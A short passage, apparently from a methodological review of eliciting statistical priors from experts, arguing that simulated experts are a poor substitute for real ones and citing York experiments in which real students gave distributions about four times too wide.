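None of these studies elicited priors from working experts through both choices and direct questions and then checked both priors against a known benchmark, though other studies may have. Most of the evidence that choices and comparisons can recover a prior comes from simulated experts, who answer as the response model assumes. Simulations can't show how often a real nurse would contradict herself, whether she would tire after 40 questions, or whether her errors would follow the assumed pattern.

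The York experiments show why simulated experts are a poor substitute for real ones. A simulated student with 240 patients' worth of evidence would have given a distribution of nearly the correct width by either bisection or roulette, apart from rounding. The real students gave distributions almost four times too wide, an error much larger than any difference between the two methods.
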